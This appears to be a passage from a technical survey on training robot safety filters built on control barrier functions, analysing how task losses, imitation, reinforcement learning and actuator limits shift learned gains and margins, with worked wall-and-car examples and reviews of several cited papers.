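The task loss pushes the filter in a one-sided way because the gradient is zero in states where the filter is idle. If the loss scores states one at a time, a filter that should have started braking earlier gets no gradient from the states where it failed to brake. It gets a gradient only from the states where it did brake, and there a speed loss penalizes the braking.

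### Drift in the wall example

For the robot at the wall, the filter's output when active is u = αh − m. With the loss ½(u − 1)², which rewards driving at 1 m/s,

∂ℓ/∂α = −(1 − u)h

∂ℓ/∂m = 1 − u

Descent raises α and lowers m wherever the filter holds the robot below 1 m/s. The sizes differ, as these values for α = 1 and m = 0.1 show:

| Distance h | Speed u | Gradient for the gain | Gradient for the margin |
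|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.4 m/s | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 m | 0 m/s | −0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0 m | −0.1 m/s | 0 | 1.10 |

The gain multiplies h, which is zero at the wall, so the gain's gradient vanishes there. The safety proof holds for any gain for the same reason. The margin's gradient is largest at the wall, where the margin matters most.

An unprotected margin therefore fails quickly. Suppose the training states are spread evenly over the last metre and the step size is 0.1. The first step lowers the margin from 0.1 to 0.04 and the second lowers it to −0.013, while the gain rises only from 1 to 1.04. The robot then comes to rest 1.2 cm beyond the wall's surface. If training continues, the loss reaches zero only at a margin of −1 or lower, where the filter permits 1 m/s at the wall.

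With the margin fixed at zero, the task loss keeps pushing the gain up, but more and more slowly. The average loss over the last metre is 1/(6α), so no finite gain is best, but the gradient shrinks as 1/α². With a constant step size, the gain takes about 140 steps to reach 2, 2,500 to reach 5 and 20,000 to reach 10. In a short training run, the gain can therefore appear to have converged while it is still rising. If the gain is parameterised with a sigmoid, it cannot rise past the limit α_max.

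A gain network can output a different gain at each distance h, and the loss there is zero once the gain reaches 1/h. This gain grows without bound as the robot nears the wall and lets it drive into the wall at full speed. A cap on the network's output keeps the gain well below 1/h.

Joint training is often meant to loosen the filter. Zhao and colleagues learn the barrier parameters together with the controller because fixed, hand-tuned parameters often make the filtered controller too conservative.

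### Imitation copies the teacher's caution

Now suppose a careful teacher supplies the correct action, driving at 0.5h. With the filter active and no margin, the loss is ½(αh − 0.5h)² and its derivative with respect to α is (α − 0.5)h², so the gain falls to 0.5 if it starts at 1 and rises to 0.5 if it starts at 0.2. The imitation loss does not inherently favor speed, so the trained filter is about as cautious as the demonstrations, at least in the states they cover.

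In their merging-traffic study, Xiao and colleagues trained ten networks on each of two teachers. The gap to the car ahead, divided by the follower's speed, had to stay at or above 1.8 seconds. One teacher solved the full optimal-control problem and drove exactly at this limit from about six seconds into the run. The other combined optimal control with a barrier function and stayed above it. Networks with a barrier layer kept to the limit throughout when trained on the second teacher. When trained on the first, they sometimes dipped slightly below it, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the time between control steps. Networks without the layer could violate the limit with either teacher.

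In both cases the gain fell when the barrier constraint became active during a run after training. This result does not show whether training raised or lowered the gain overall, because the paper does not report the gain before training.

BarrierNet's best-known comparison is the 2D navigation test from the same 2021 paper, in which a wheeled robot had to reach various destinations around a round obstacle with a radius of 6 m. Xiao and colleagues compared three controllers, using 100 trajectories as training data: a plain network, a network behind a barrier filter with fixed parameters, and BarrierNet. The plain network hit the obstacle. The fixed filter avoided it, but its commands jumped near the obstacle and its path swung wide of the teacher's. BarrierNet avoided the obstacle and stayed close to the teacher's path. When Xiao and colleagues enlarged the obstacle after training, the plain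 network drove the same path and collided, while both filtered controllers adjusted.

The size of the improvement is unknown because the paper shows trajectories and control curves but no average errors. The teacher that produced the demonstrations was a high-order barrier controller, so some setting of the gains could reproduce them well, and BarrierNet could learn that setting. The paper also suggests that the fixed filter's parameters may have been badly chosen. The test therefore shows that training can recover a teacher's degree of caution from its demonstrations. The paper does not compare BarrierNet with a fixed filter that uses the teacher's own gains, which would have been a stronger baseline.

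A designer can also mix imitation with a task loss and control where the task loss applies. *Learned Control Barrier Function For Reactive Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Vo, 2026) trains a controller for a small wheeled robot from human driving. A network takes the goal position, the robot's motion and recent laser scans, and predicts the commands and a gain between 0.1 and 10. The loss has an imitation term with weight 1 and a goal-reaching term with weight 0.5, which is also multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1. To compute the gate, the method passes the command of a simple goal-seeking controller through the same filter and measures how much the filter changes it. The gate is near zero when the change is large.

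The gate switches off the push towards speed where it would loosen the filter, since the filter's parameters receive gradients only where the filter acts. The demonstrations then determine how cautious the filter is near obstacles. But the gate depends on the gain, so if gradients flow through it, training can lower the loss by making the filter stricter, which shrinks the gate and, with it, the goal term. Stopping the gradient at the gate prevents this. Vo reports better driving through narrow passages and U-shaped obstacles in unseen laboratory layouts than with two controllers whose filter parameters were fixed.

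### Losses over whole trajectories

A loss that scores single states does not measure how the gain affects later states. Training through simulated runs, often called differentiable rollouts, accounts for this effect because the gradient passes back through every step of the run.

In the wall example, the effect of α on speed changes sign over time. A robot that starts 1 m from the wall moves at speed αe^(−αt), and the derivative of that speed with respect to α is (1 − αt)e^(−αt). At α = 1, a slightly higher gain makes the robot faster for the first second and slower after that, because by then it is already closer to the wall.

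Add up the loss ½(u − 1)² over ten seconds. Multiplying out the square gives

5 − (distance covered) + ½ ∫u² dt

For all but the lowest gains, the robot covers nearly the whole metre in ten seconds, so the distance barely changes with the gain. The loss therefore varies mainly through its last term, which grows with the gain. The total is 4.45 at α = 5, 4.25 at α = 1 and 4.12 at α = 0.37, which is the minimum. Descent from α = 1 therefore lowers the gain, whereas the same loss raised it when each state counted separately.

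Training on rollouts can also make the filter less cautious. If the loss is the squared distance to a goal at the wall, summed over the run, every increase in the gain reduces it. To predict which way the gain will drift, a designer has to look at the loss over the whole run, because a loss that seems to reward speed may not do so.

Chen and colleagues use a loss of the second type, the squared distance from the goal at the end of a run plus 0.1 times the integral of the squared distance over the run. They average the loss over 512 random starting points for each gradient step and simulate in steps of 0.02 seconds. They train the gain together with the nominal controller and the cost matrix, starting the gain at 5 in every test.

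Plain gradient descent could make the nominal controller unstable during training, and the loss would then diverge. To prevent this, each update solves a small optimisation problem that keeps the nominal controller stabilising, the cost matrix positive definite and the gain positive. If training starts from parameters that satisfy these conditions, every later iterate provably satisfies them too, even when the gradient is only estimated from sampled runs. So a designer can stop training at any step and still have a valid filter.

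They ran three tests with a robot that moves in the plane and chooses its velocity directly:

| Safe region | Unwanted resting points before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a disc | Two, one of them stable | None observed |
| Outside one round obstacle | One, stable | The runs suggest one, unstable |
| Among five elliptical obstacles inside a box | Four, three of them stable | Some remain, all unstable |

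A resting point traps every robot that starts nearby if it is stable, but almost none if it is unstable. In the second test, a linear controller with this kind of filter can do no better than one unwanted resting point. In all the sampled runs, the trained controllers brought the robot to the goal and kept it in the safe region.

The learned gain cannot have removed these points. At a resting point where the filter is active, dh/dt is zero and the barrier constraint holds with equality, so κ(h) = 0 and the point lies on the boundary h = 0, whatever the gain. Whether a robot at such a point stays there depends on how it moves along the boundary. The gain α does not affect that motion either, because it appears only in the product αh, which is zero there. The nominal controller and the cost matrix determine whether the trap exists, though the gain can affect which starting points lead to it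 and how fast the robot approaches it.

For example, suppose the goal is 2 m from the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 1 m, and the robot is directly behind the obstacle, 3 m from the goal. The nominal controller drives the robot forwards at 1 m/s per metre of distance and sideways towards the centre line at 4 m/s per metre. If the filter weights forward and sideways changes equally, the robot gets stuck behind the obstacle. It escapes if training lowers the sideways gain below 3, or if training leaves the policy alone and lowers the filter's weight on sideways changes to less than 0.75 times the forward weight. Changing α alone does not free the robot.

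In the third test, training could not remove some of the filter's caution. To avoid solving a quadratic program with many constraints, Chen and colleagues merge all the barrier functions into one smooth function that never exceeds the smallest of them. The merged function can be lower than the smallest by up to (ln M)/β, where M is the number of barriers and β is a smoothing parameter. With β = 5 and counting only the five ellipses, this bound is 0.32 in the units of h. Training does not change β, so it cannot reduce this margin to gain speed.

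### Reinforcement learning and the cost of infeasibility

The effect of reinforcement learning on the gain depends on where the filter sits. If the algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment, the gain receives no gradient and keeps the value the designer chose. Alternatively, the policy can output the gain as an extra action. Dzhumageldyev and colleagues describe an earlier method by Sabouni and colleagues (2024) that does this for a predictive controller, and argue that it learns inefficiently from data because no gradient passes through the controller.

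Their own method passes the gradient through the controller. The predictive controller's optimal cost serves as the estimate Q of how expensive an action will turn out to be. Training adjusts the parameters so that this estimate matches the observed cost. For the decay rate γ in the barrier constraint, the derivative of the estimate is

∂Q/∂γ = −μh

where μ ≥ 0 is the constraint's multiplier, meaning how much the constraint currently adds to the cost per unit of tightening. The update is then

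γ ← γ − (step size) × τ × μh

where τ is the observed cost minus the predicted cost. When a run turns out more expensive than predicted, the update tightens the filter. When it turns out cheaper, the update loosens the filter. As in the closed form, an idle constraint gives no update, and the update fades to zero at the boundary.

The direction therefore depends on what the cost includes. Dzhumageldyev and colleagues add the total slack to the cost, multiplied by 1,000 in their first experiment and 100,000 in the second. The planner uses slack when it can't find a plan that satisfies the barrier constraints, so failing to find one near an obstacle produces a large unexpected cost.

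In the second experiment, the controller with the feedforward network hit the first moving obstacle at steps 16 and 17 before training. The decay rate for that obstacle changed the most during training. It fell, and the system started to slow earlier. This is the clearest published case of joint training making a filter more cautious, although the cost also fell. With the recurrent network, the rate fell less sharply and the system passed closer to the obstacle.

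The first experiment shows that any one learned decay rate should be interpreted with caution, because opposite settings can serve the same task when other parameters, here the weights on the final state, change too. With the neural network, the decay rate fell near the fixed obstacle. With the optimal-decay version, the rate that the planner computed online rose to a sharp peak near the same obstacle, because the system arrived faster and needed a looser constraint to remain feasible. Both versions reduced the cost by about two thirds.

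The wall example shows how an infeasibility penalty stops the upward drift of the gain α. The filter makes a robot that arrives at 1 m/s brake at α m/s². If the brakes can deliver only 3 m/s² and we add a penalty of ½(α − 3)² for any α above 3 to the average loss 1/(6α), the gain settles at about 3.02. This is slightly above the braking limit, and a larger reward for speed would push it higher. A hard upper limit on the gain prevents this overshoot.

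### Human preference

The haptic system of Zhang and Tron lets a pilot ask for more caution as easily as for less. At a few moments in a replayed flight, the pilot scales the force on the hand controller up or down without changing its direction. A Gaussian process, a standard way to interpolate between sparse data points, fills in the scale for the rest of the flight, returning it to 1 where the pilot gave no opinion. An optimiser then changes the gains until the filter's forces match the scaled ones.

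In a flight simulator experiment, training ran for 120 epochs on 358 samples. The unlearned filter had a mean squared force error of 1.88. Learning one pair of gains shared by all obstacles reduced it to 1.51, and learning separate pairs for the two most relevant types of obstacle reduced it to 1.45. Most of the total 23% reduction came from the shared pair. Giving more weight to samples close to the pilot's edits gave a worse error of 1.57.

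The improvement is modest, and the test was easy, since Zhang and Tron measured the error on the samples they had trained on. Some error has to remain, because the pilot can change the force at any moment while the filter has only a few constants. They also flew a real quadrotor after a pilot asked for stronger forces near one obstacle, none near a second and weaker forces near a third, and the forces changed as requested. The flights before and after learning followed different paths, so Zhang and Tron present this as a demonstration rather than a measurement.

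The missing gradient in idle states limits this method too. The training set leaves out every sample in which the filter produced no force, and scaling a force of zero gives zero. A pilot who wants a warning to begin earlier than it did in the recording can't ask for that directly, but can only ask for a stronger force later on and hope that the fitted gains also make the warning start earlier.

### Which papers publish the learned gains

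| Work | Training signal | What it reports about the gain | Trained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, 2021 | Imitation of a controller | Falls when the constraint becomes active (merging); varies along the path (navigation) | Curves |
| Vo | Human driving and a gated goal term | Adapts to nearby obstacles | Curves |
| Chen and colleagues | Differentiable rollouts | Starts at 5 | None |
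| Dzhumageldyev and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with a cost for slack | Falls near obstacles in the neural versions | Curves |
| Zhang and Tron | Forces that a pilot prefers | Only the resulting forces | None |

None of these papers gives the gain's value both before and after training. The algebra implies that a speed loss pushes the gain up, and this very likely happens in practice, but these experiments don't document it. The only paper that describes a change over training reports that the gain fell. Logging the gain, the margin and the share of states in which the filter was active at every epoch would fill this gap with little extra work.

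### How a policy comes to lean on its filter

When the filter is active in the wall example, the robot's speed is αh whatever the policy proposes, so the gain gets a gradient and the policy gets none. When the filter is idle, only the policy gets a gradient. With several actuators, the policy still gets a gradient in the directions that the constraint leaves free, but not in the direction that the filter corrects.

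Suppose two training runs imitate the careful teacher, which drives at 0.5h, and both start with a gain of 1. In the first, the policy initially proposes 1 m/s everywhere. The filter is active throughout the last metre, so the gain falls to 0.5 and the policy never changes there. In the second, the policy initially proposes 0.2h. The filter is inactive, so the gain stays at 1 and the policy learns to propose 0.5h. The two trained robots behave identically in the last metre and have the same loss. Without the filter, however, the first hits the wall at 1 m/s, while the second never reaches it.

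The two trained driving networks with barrier layers had such different gains because the loss determines only the final action, and many pairs of policy and gain produce the same action. A low trained gain is therefore weak evidence of a careful system. The gain may be low because the policy constantly pushes toward the safety limit and the filter does all the braking, while a high gain may accompany a policy that rarely needs correction.

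*CBF-RL* measures how strong the dependence can be, with a fixed gain. Its authors trained policies to steer a simulated robot between obstacles in the plane, using 4,096 parallel environments, and tested each on 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no safety reward | | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | | 91.9% |
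| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained behind it did worse than a policy trained with no safety measures. That makes sense, because the second policy had experienced collisions and their penalties during training. The safety reward penalizes the policy when its proposed action violates the barrier condition or differs from the filtered action, so the policy gets feedback on unsafe proposals that the filter would otherwise hide by correcting them. With both the filter and the reward in training, removing the filter lowered performance by about six percentage points. Under Gaussian noise in the dynamics with a standard deviation of a fifth of the maximum speed, the policy trained with both still reached 91.7% without the filter, against 87.6% for the policy trained with the reward alone.

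If the gain is trainable, training can reduce a safety penalty by raising the gain instead of improving the policy. The reward in *CBF-RL* penalises proposals that violate the barrier condition. For a robot at distance h from a wall that proposes to approach it at speed k, this term is αh − k whenever that is negative. At half a metre and 1 m/s, the penalty is 0.5 when α = 1. The policy can remove it by proposing 0.5 m/s, but raising α to 2 also removes it, and that only loosens the filter. This doesn't happen in *CBF-RL*, where the gain is fixed. With a trainable gain, the reward should use a copy of the gain that is treated as a constant when computing gradients.

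The policy's dependence on the filter is harmless as long as the filter stays in place and works, but it becomes a hazard if an engineer removes the filter or the filter fails. If someone later lowers the gain by hand to be safe, the policy may also perform worse than one trained at the lower gain from the start.

### Lower caution and a failed proof are separate outcomes

The upward drift of the gain during joint training does not by itself invalidate the safety guarantee. For a first-order barrier with an exact model, the robot approaches the wall faster with a gain of 5 than with a gain of 1, but the safety proof holds for both. A real machine needs stronger brakes and faster control to follow a high gain, and the theorem assumes it has them.

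Reducing the margin from a generous value to the measured model error only makes the filter less cautious. Below the measured error, the proof still holds for the model, but the real robot can cross the boundary. For the wheels that ran 0.1 m/s too fast, that happens at any margin below 0.1. Below zero, the proof fails for the model as well. The loss changes smoothly across all these values, so the training curve doesn't show when the margin passes either threshold.

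With high-order barriers, a more cautious gain can remove a machine's safety guarantee. The car that starts half a metre from the wall at 1 m/s is in the certified set if one of its two gains is at least 2. If imitating a careful driver lowers both gains to 1.5, the filter becomes stricter and the car's starting state is no longer in the certified set.

A speed loss can also push the first gain in an unexpected direction. The car's limit with constant gains is

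a ≤ p₁p₂h − (p₁ + p₂)v

and its derivatives are

∂a/∂p₂ = p₁h − v

∂a/∂p₁ = p₂h − v

when the limit is active. In the certified set defined by p₁, the first is never negative, so a loss that punishes braking raises p₂ as expected. The second is negative whenever v is greater than p₂h, and there the same loss *lowers* p₁. At 1 m and 0.8 m/s, with p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0.6, the filter demands braking at 0.68 m/s². Lowering p₁ to 0.5 reduces that to 0.58, so the loss improves at that instant.

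These are the states in which a filter that omits the derivative of p₁ loses its guarantee when p₁ falls. Training a gain network state by state on such a loss therefore pushes it towards the kind of drop in p₁ that made the car hit the wall while obeying its constraint. If the constraint includes the derivative, a fast drop immediately requires more braking, so the apparent benefit disappears.

In some designs, the task loss trains more than gains and margins. The network in Vo's thesis predicts both the gain and an offset between 0.1 and 0.5 m. The filter evaluates the barrier at a point that far ahead of the robot's centre, which lets it correct steering as well as speed. However, the offset is part of h, so changing it changes the safe set. If the barrier's radius is the smallest that still covers the robot's body, an obstacle straight ahead must be at least twice the offset away from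 the robot's surface, which is 0.2 m for the smallest offset and 1 m for the largest. A robot with half a metre of clearance can therefore go from inside the safe set to outside it without moving, because the network changed the offset. The filter also has a slack variable with a quadratic penalty, so its barrier constraint is soft. Both the changing offset and the slack threaten the safety proof more than the learned gain does.

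The gains in the haptic study need a similar check before anyone reuses them in a filter that controls a robot. Zhang and Tron write the second-order condition as

d²h/dt² ≥ −k₁h − k₂ dh/dt

and require k₁ and k₂ to be positive and bounded. That keeps the motion stable, but it doesn't stop h from crossing zero. A chain of two barrier conditions with real gains also needs k₂² ≥ 4k₁. With k₁ = k₂ = 1, a car that starts at rest 1 m from a wall and keeps pushing reaches the wall after 2.4 seconds at 0.30 m/s, with its constraint satisfied all the way. In the haptic system this costs nothing, because the filter only produces a force. To make such gains safe for control, a designer can train p₁ and p₂ as positive numbers and compute k₁ = p₁p₂ and k₂ = p₁ + p₂ from them, which satisfies the inequality for every value the optimiser can reach.

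## Keeping the filter solvable under actuator limits

The invariance proof assumes that every state in the certified set has an action that satisfies both the barrier condition and the actuator limits. A training loss that rewards speed can break this assumption by raising a gain until the machine has to brake harder than it can. The training curve often doesn't show this, because the simulated runs rarely reach the states where the filter has no solution.

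### A gain that looks fine in training

Take the car that drives at a standing wall, with a top speed of 10 m/s and brakes that can deliver 5 m/s². With ψ₁ = p₁h − v and constant gains, the filter demands braking of

b = p₁v − p₂ψ₁

whenever this is positive and the policy keeps pushing forwards. Set both gains to p and start the car far away at top speed. The filter begins to act 20/p metres from the wall, and from then on it demands

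b(t) = 10p²t e^(−pt)

The braking demand peaks at t = 1/p with a value of 10p/e, or about 3.68p. It stays within the brakes' limit for every gain up to about 1.36, so an engineer who trains and tests on such runs would accept any gain below that.

The certified set contains every state with v ≤ ph, including states that these runs never visit. At p = 1 it contains a car 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s. In that state ψ₁ is zero and the filter requires braking at 10 m/s², twice what the brakes can deliver. Full braking would stop the car in exactly 10 m, so it could just avoid a crash, but no available action satisfies the filter. At p = 1.36 the set also contains a car at 10 m/s only 7.4 m from the wall, which hits the wall at 5.1 m/s even if it brakes fully from the start.

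Runs that start far from the obstacle don't reach these states. In those runs, ψ₁ is 10 m/s when the filter begins to act and decays no faster than e^(−pt), so the car is slow by the time ψ₁ is close to zero. A real car can reach a small ψ₁ at high speed if a pedestrian steps out or the camera detects an obstacle late.

Even when training reaches an infeasible state, that state may contribute nothing to learning. If the code clips the filter's output to the brake limit, the output is 5 m/s² whatever the gain, so its derivative with respect to the gain is zero at that step. If the code does not clip, the solver returns no solution and the run stops. Liu and colleagues report that infeasible programs often ended training early in the previous version of their method.

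### A ceiling computed from the actuators

Inside the certified set ψ₁ is never negative, so the demand never exceeds p₁v. It reaches that value on the boundary ψ₁ = 0, and the worst case is 10p₁ at top speed. Every state in the set therefore has an allowed action exactly when

p₁ ≤ 5/10 = 0.5

The second gain does not appear in this condition, so training may choose any positive p₂. A sigmoid with an upper limit of 0.5 keeps p₁ below the ceiling. This guarantee holds if the two numbers that set the ceiling are right. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the ceiling drops to 0.3.

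The condition is stricter if the first gain, p₁, falls during a run, because the constraint then includes the gain's rate of change. If p₁ can fall by up to r per second, the condition becomes p₁ + r/p₁ ≤ 0.5. A gain that moves between 0.2 and 0.4 can then fall by at most 0.04 per second, with p₂ at least 0.2.

The ceiling makes the filter cautious. At 10 m/s the certified set now starts 20 m from the wall, twice the stopping distance. The straight line v ≤ p₁h causes this loss, since the speed from which a car can just stop grows with the square root of the distance. For a general first class-K function κ₁, the demand on the boundary is κ₁′(h)κ₁(h), where κ₁′ is the slope. A function that is linear close to the wall and follows a square root further out keeps this product below any chosen braking rate β:

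κ₁(h) = ph, if h ≤ β/p²

κ₁(h) = √(2βh − β²/p²), if h > β/p²

With β = 5 and p = 2, the car may drive at 10 m/s until it is 10.6 m from the wall. Training can set β as high as 5 and p to any positive value, and the condition doesn't include a top speed. So when actuator limits matter, it helps to learn the shape of the class-K function in terms of a braking rate, which has an obvious physical limit, and not only a gain.

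### Removing the states that the actuators cannot handle

Few machines are simple enough for such a formula. Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, give a general construction that shrinks the safe set until the actuators can defend what is left. It starts from h and defines

b₁(x) = min over all available u of [dh/dt + κ₀(h)]

Where b₁ is nonnegative, even the worst available action satisfies the barrier condition for h. The construction then treats b₁ as a barrier function and can repeat the process to get b₂ and so on. The certified set consists of the states where h and all the later functions are nonnegative. If every state in this set has an available action that satisfies the condition for the last function, any Lipschitz controller that picks such actions keeps the machine in the set. When the action does not appear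 in dh/dt, taking the minimum over actions changes nothing, and the first step is the same as in the ordinary high-order chain.

Their smallest example is dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1 and the rule x ≤ 2. At x = 2 the state grows at a rate of at least 1 whatever the controller does, so no gain can make the original safe set invariant. With a linear κ₀ of gain k, one step of the construction gives

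b₁ = 2k − 1 − (k + 1)x

so the certified set becomes x ≤ (2k − 1)/(k + 1). At k = 2 this is x ≤ 1, the largest set that any controller can hold. At k = 3 it is x ≤ 1.25, and from 1.25 the state escapes even at full effort. A task loss that likes a larger certified set would push k from 2 towards 3, and the construction itself does not prevent that. The guarantee comes from the final check, and the designer has to repeat it whenever training moves a gain in the chain.

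Suppose the car's maximum acceleration is 3 m/s² and both gains are 1. Extending the construction one step beyond ψ₁ gives b₂ = h − 2v − 3. At 10 m/s, the car must now be at least 23 m from the wall to be in the certified set, so the state at 10 m and 10 m/s is no longer included. On the boundary of this smaller set, the filter never demands more than 5 m/s² of braking, so gains of 1 are valid there. But a forward-moving car can never come closer than 3 m to the wall, because the construction requires full throttle to be harmless at every moment.

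Agrawal and Panagou tested the method on a simulated car that follows a slower one, with acceleration limited to 0.25 g and a required gap of 1.8 seconds. They chose the three class-K functions arbitrarily, one of them a square root, and used two steps. The car began braking at 2.9 seconds and stayed safe. With an ordinary barrier filter whose output was clipped, the car began braking at 5.0 seconds, reached the acceleration limit at 5.9 seconds and left the safe set.

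To check validity, they searched the certified set for the state with the smallest margin and found a minimum of 2.33. A negative minimum would disprove validity. The search is a non-convex optimisation, so a standard solver can stop at a local minimum, and a positive result proves validity only if the solver has found the global one. Kim and colleagues consider globally valid gains hard to identify under actuator limits and often too conservative, so they validate gains online instead.

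*Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees for Safety* (Rabiee and Hoagg, 2023) makes the action part of the state and controls it through a new input, so that an actuator limit becomes another barrier constraint. A soft minimum then combines the actuator and safety barriers into a single function. The resulting controller is always feasible and keeps the state where the combined function is nonnegative. As with the chain, the certified set belongs to the combined function, not the original h, so training its parameters requires tracking that set.

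### Several constraints at once

Lowering the gains does not always restore feasibility. Suppose a robot that chooses its speed u stands between a wall ahead, at distance h₁, and an obstacle that approaches from behind at 1 m/s, at distance h₂. With the same gain α for both, the constraints are

u ≤ αh₁ and u ≥ 1 − αh₂

An allowed speed exists only if α(h₁ + h₂) ≥ 1. With 0.4 m on each side, no speed is allowed at α = 1, and the smallest gain that works is α = 1.25. If the obstacle stops half a metre from the wall, a gain of 2 is enough throughout. The cautious, low-gain filter fails here because each constraint restricts the speed early, and no speed satisfies both.

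Parwana and Panagou call constraints compatible when at least one available action satisfies all of them. For their rate-tunable barrier functions, they prove that, assuming safe trajectories stay in a bounded region, the safe sets can stay invariant if and only if some control trajectory keeps the constraints compatible with gains that vary suitably over time. Suitable gains therefore exist for every safe behaviour, but the theorem does not provide them.

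To supply them, Parwana and Panagou impose a lower bound on each gain. Each link of the chain requires

pₖ ≥ −(dψₖ₋₁/dt)/ψₖ₋₁

which is the rate at which that link is falling, relative to its current value. Their rule predicts the state one sample ahead and multiplies this bound by a safety factor of at least 1. It then uses either the result or the gain that the designer wanted, whichever is larger. The designer's gain can come from a trained network, so the rule works as a filter on the gains.

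The bound has a weakness when actuators are limited. Suppose the car is 11 m from the wall at 10 m/s with p₁ = 1, so that ψ₁ = 1. To keep the braking the constraint demands within the 5 m/s² limit, p₂ must be at least 5. Even under full braking, ψ₁ keeps falling because p₁v exceeds the deceleration. After 0.2 seconds p₂ must be at least 40, and after 0.23 seconds ψ₁ is zero and no value of p₂ is enough. With p₁ = 1 and a speed of 10 m/s, raising p₂ keeps the constraint feasible only if the car is at least 12.5 m from the wall.

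Parwana and Panagou describe their conditions as pointwise and suboptimal, and say that the optimal-decay filter does not ensure persistent feasibility for several constraints under actuator limits. The safety proof holds as long as the constraints remain compatible and the gains remain bounded. For a trained gain, the rule therefore makes infeasibility rarer, but a full guarantee needs a separate argument that the bound does not grow without limit.

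### Feasibility as a term in the loss

Liu and colleagues include feasibility in the training signal using a score called robustness, which is positive when a run satisfies the task. They extend the task to require that the next-to-last function in each barrier chain (ψ₁ for a second-order barrier) stays positive and that the actions stay within the actuator limits. Training maximises the combined score, minus a small penalty on large actions, over simulated runs from random starting states.

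The first requirement comes from a theorem that the filter has an allowed action whenever ψ₁ > 0, because a large enough last gain loosens the constraint as far as necessary. This is the same argument as for the car at 11 m, and it has the same limits. The theorem assumes the last gain can rise as needed, but in the trained controller a network outputs that gain. For example, with p₂ = 1, the car at 11 m has ψ₁ = 1, but the filter requires 9 m/s².

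In their main experiment, a simulated robot moves in the plane by choosing two accelerations, each limited to ±10. It must reach one region within two seconds and another between seconds two and five, while avoiding two obstacles. The table gives the highest score each version reached in 500 training iterations. The score covers both the task and the actuator limits.

| Barrier layer | Highest robustness | During training |
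|---|---|---|
| Gains constant within a run | About 0.45 | Sometimes below a network with no barrier layer |
| Gains that vary with position | About 0.6 | Negative at some iterations, because actions broke the limits |
| Varying gains and feasibility terms | About 0.7 | Positive throughout |

After training, all ten sampled trajectories of each version with varying gains met every requirement of the task. Several trajectories with constant gains passed through an obstacle despite the barrier layer. This may be because the filter acts only every 0.1 seconds, since Liu and colleagues warn that their guarantee holds in continuous time. In a second experiment, with a robot that steers and accelerates, the version with feasibility terms again kept a positive score throughout training.

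The increase from 0.6 to 0.7 suggests that the terms help, and the disappearance of negative scores matters more than the higher peak. But after the initial phase of training, Liu and colleagues leave the actions unconstrained and account for the actuator limits only through the score. They promise strictly feasible constraints in the abstract, but acknowledge in a remark that the feasibility terms are objectives and are "not strictly guaranteed". The method makes failure rarer from the starting states it samples.

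The effect of the feasibility terms therefore depends on the starting states. For the car, ψ₁ stays positive from every distant start, and with equal gains the brake limit becomes binding only when the gains exceed 1.36. Feasibility terms computed on those runs would allow p = 1. A designer should also start runs on the boundary ψ₁ = 0 at top speed, where the same terms would lower the first gain towards 0.5.

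### A certified set that exists before the policy

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) establish feasibility before they train the policy. Their method starts from a small base set around a resting point, in which a simple linear controller provably keeps the machine. A backup policy steers the machine toward this set from elsewhere. The certified set contains all states from which the backup policy brings the machine to the base set within a fixed time without breaking the safety rule.

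This set is invariant under actuator limits by construction, because the backup policy gives a safe path from every state in it using only available actions. For the car, the backup policy can be full braking, and the base set can be the states where the car is stopped short of the wall. The certified set is then v² ≤ 10h, so a car moving at 10 m/s must be at least 10 m from the wall, which is its stopping distance under full braking.

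In the first phase of training, reinforcement learning trains the backup policy to reach the base set quickly and safely from as many states as possible, which enlarges the certified set. The backup policy needs no certificate of its own because the filter simulates it forward from the current state at every step. A poor backup policy therefore makes the certified set smaller but not invalid. In the second phase, the backup policy is frozen and the task policy trains through a layer that projects its proposed actions onto the allowed ones. Freezing the backup policy prevents the task loss from changing the certified set, unlike in a high-order chain.

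The layer predicts the backup path from the current state and imposes a barrier condition at each point along it. Yun and colleagues cite an earlier theorem to state that the backup action always satisfies these conditions, but in the car example this depends on the layer's class-K function κ. From 11 m and 10 m/s, one second into the predicted stop, the car is 3.5 m from the wall and moving at 5 m/s. With κ(h) = h, the condition at that point requires 5 ≤ 3.5, and no available action satisfies it. With κ(h) = √(10h) or any larger function, the backup action satisfies the condition from every state in the set. If κ is trainable, it therefore needs a lower bound, whereas the ordinary chain needs an upper bound on p₁.

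Yun and colleagues prove that the best policy from the second phase is the best among all policies that this backup can certify. The method can't find a faster safe policy that needs states outside the set. A longer backup time enlarges the set but adds constraints to the layer. They report no safety violations and better performance than every baseline on a lane-keeping task and on an aerobatic loop with a simulated quadrotor that has ten state variables. The guarantee requires a known, deterministic model because the filter relies on the simulated backup path.

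### When no action is allowed at run time

The actuator limits belong inside the quadratic program. Suppose two actuators can each deliver at most 1, the policy proposes zero, and the barrier constraint is 2u₁ + u₂ ≥ 2.8. Without the limits, the filter returns (1.12, 0.56). Clipping this to (1, 0.56) lowers 2u₁ + u₂ to 2.56, which violates the constraint. With the limits included, the solver returns (1, 0.8), which satisfies the constraint, and it reports infeasibility only if no action within the limits does.

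When the filter has no solution, the controller must still output a command. The table shows the car's motion starting 11 m from the wall at 10 m/s, with both gains set to 1, while the policy keeps commanding acceleration toward the wall.

| Response | What the car does | What is left of the safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Execute the policy's proposal | Hits the wall at 10 m/s | Nothing |
| Clip the filter's demand to the brake limit | Hits the wall at 0.22 m/s after 3.0 s | Nothing beyond the moment of failure |
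| Add slack with a high weight | Nearly the same as clipping | As for clipping |
| Raise p₂ as far as necessary | Brakes fully for 0.23 s, then has no allowed action again | The proof holds until then |
| Brake fully until the car stands still | Stops 1 m short of the wall | No collision, although the car leaves the certified set of the chain |

Clipping fails even though the car has enough room to stop. The car brakes fully for 1.3 seconds, until the braking the filter requires falls to 5 m/s², and then brakes only as hard as the filter requires. By then ψ₁ is negative, so the car is outside the certified set, where following the filter no longer prevents a collision. An emergency stop has to continue until the machine is back in a set proven safe, and the filter having a solution again is not evidence that it is.

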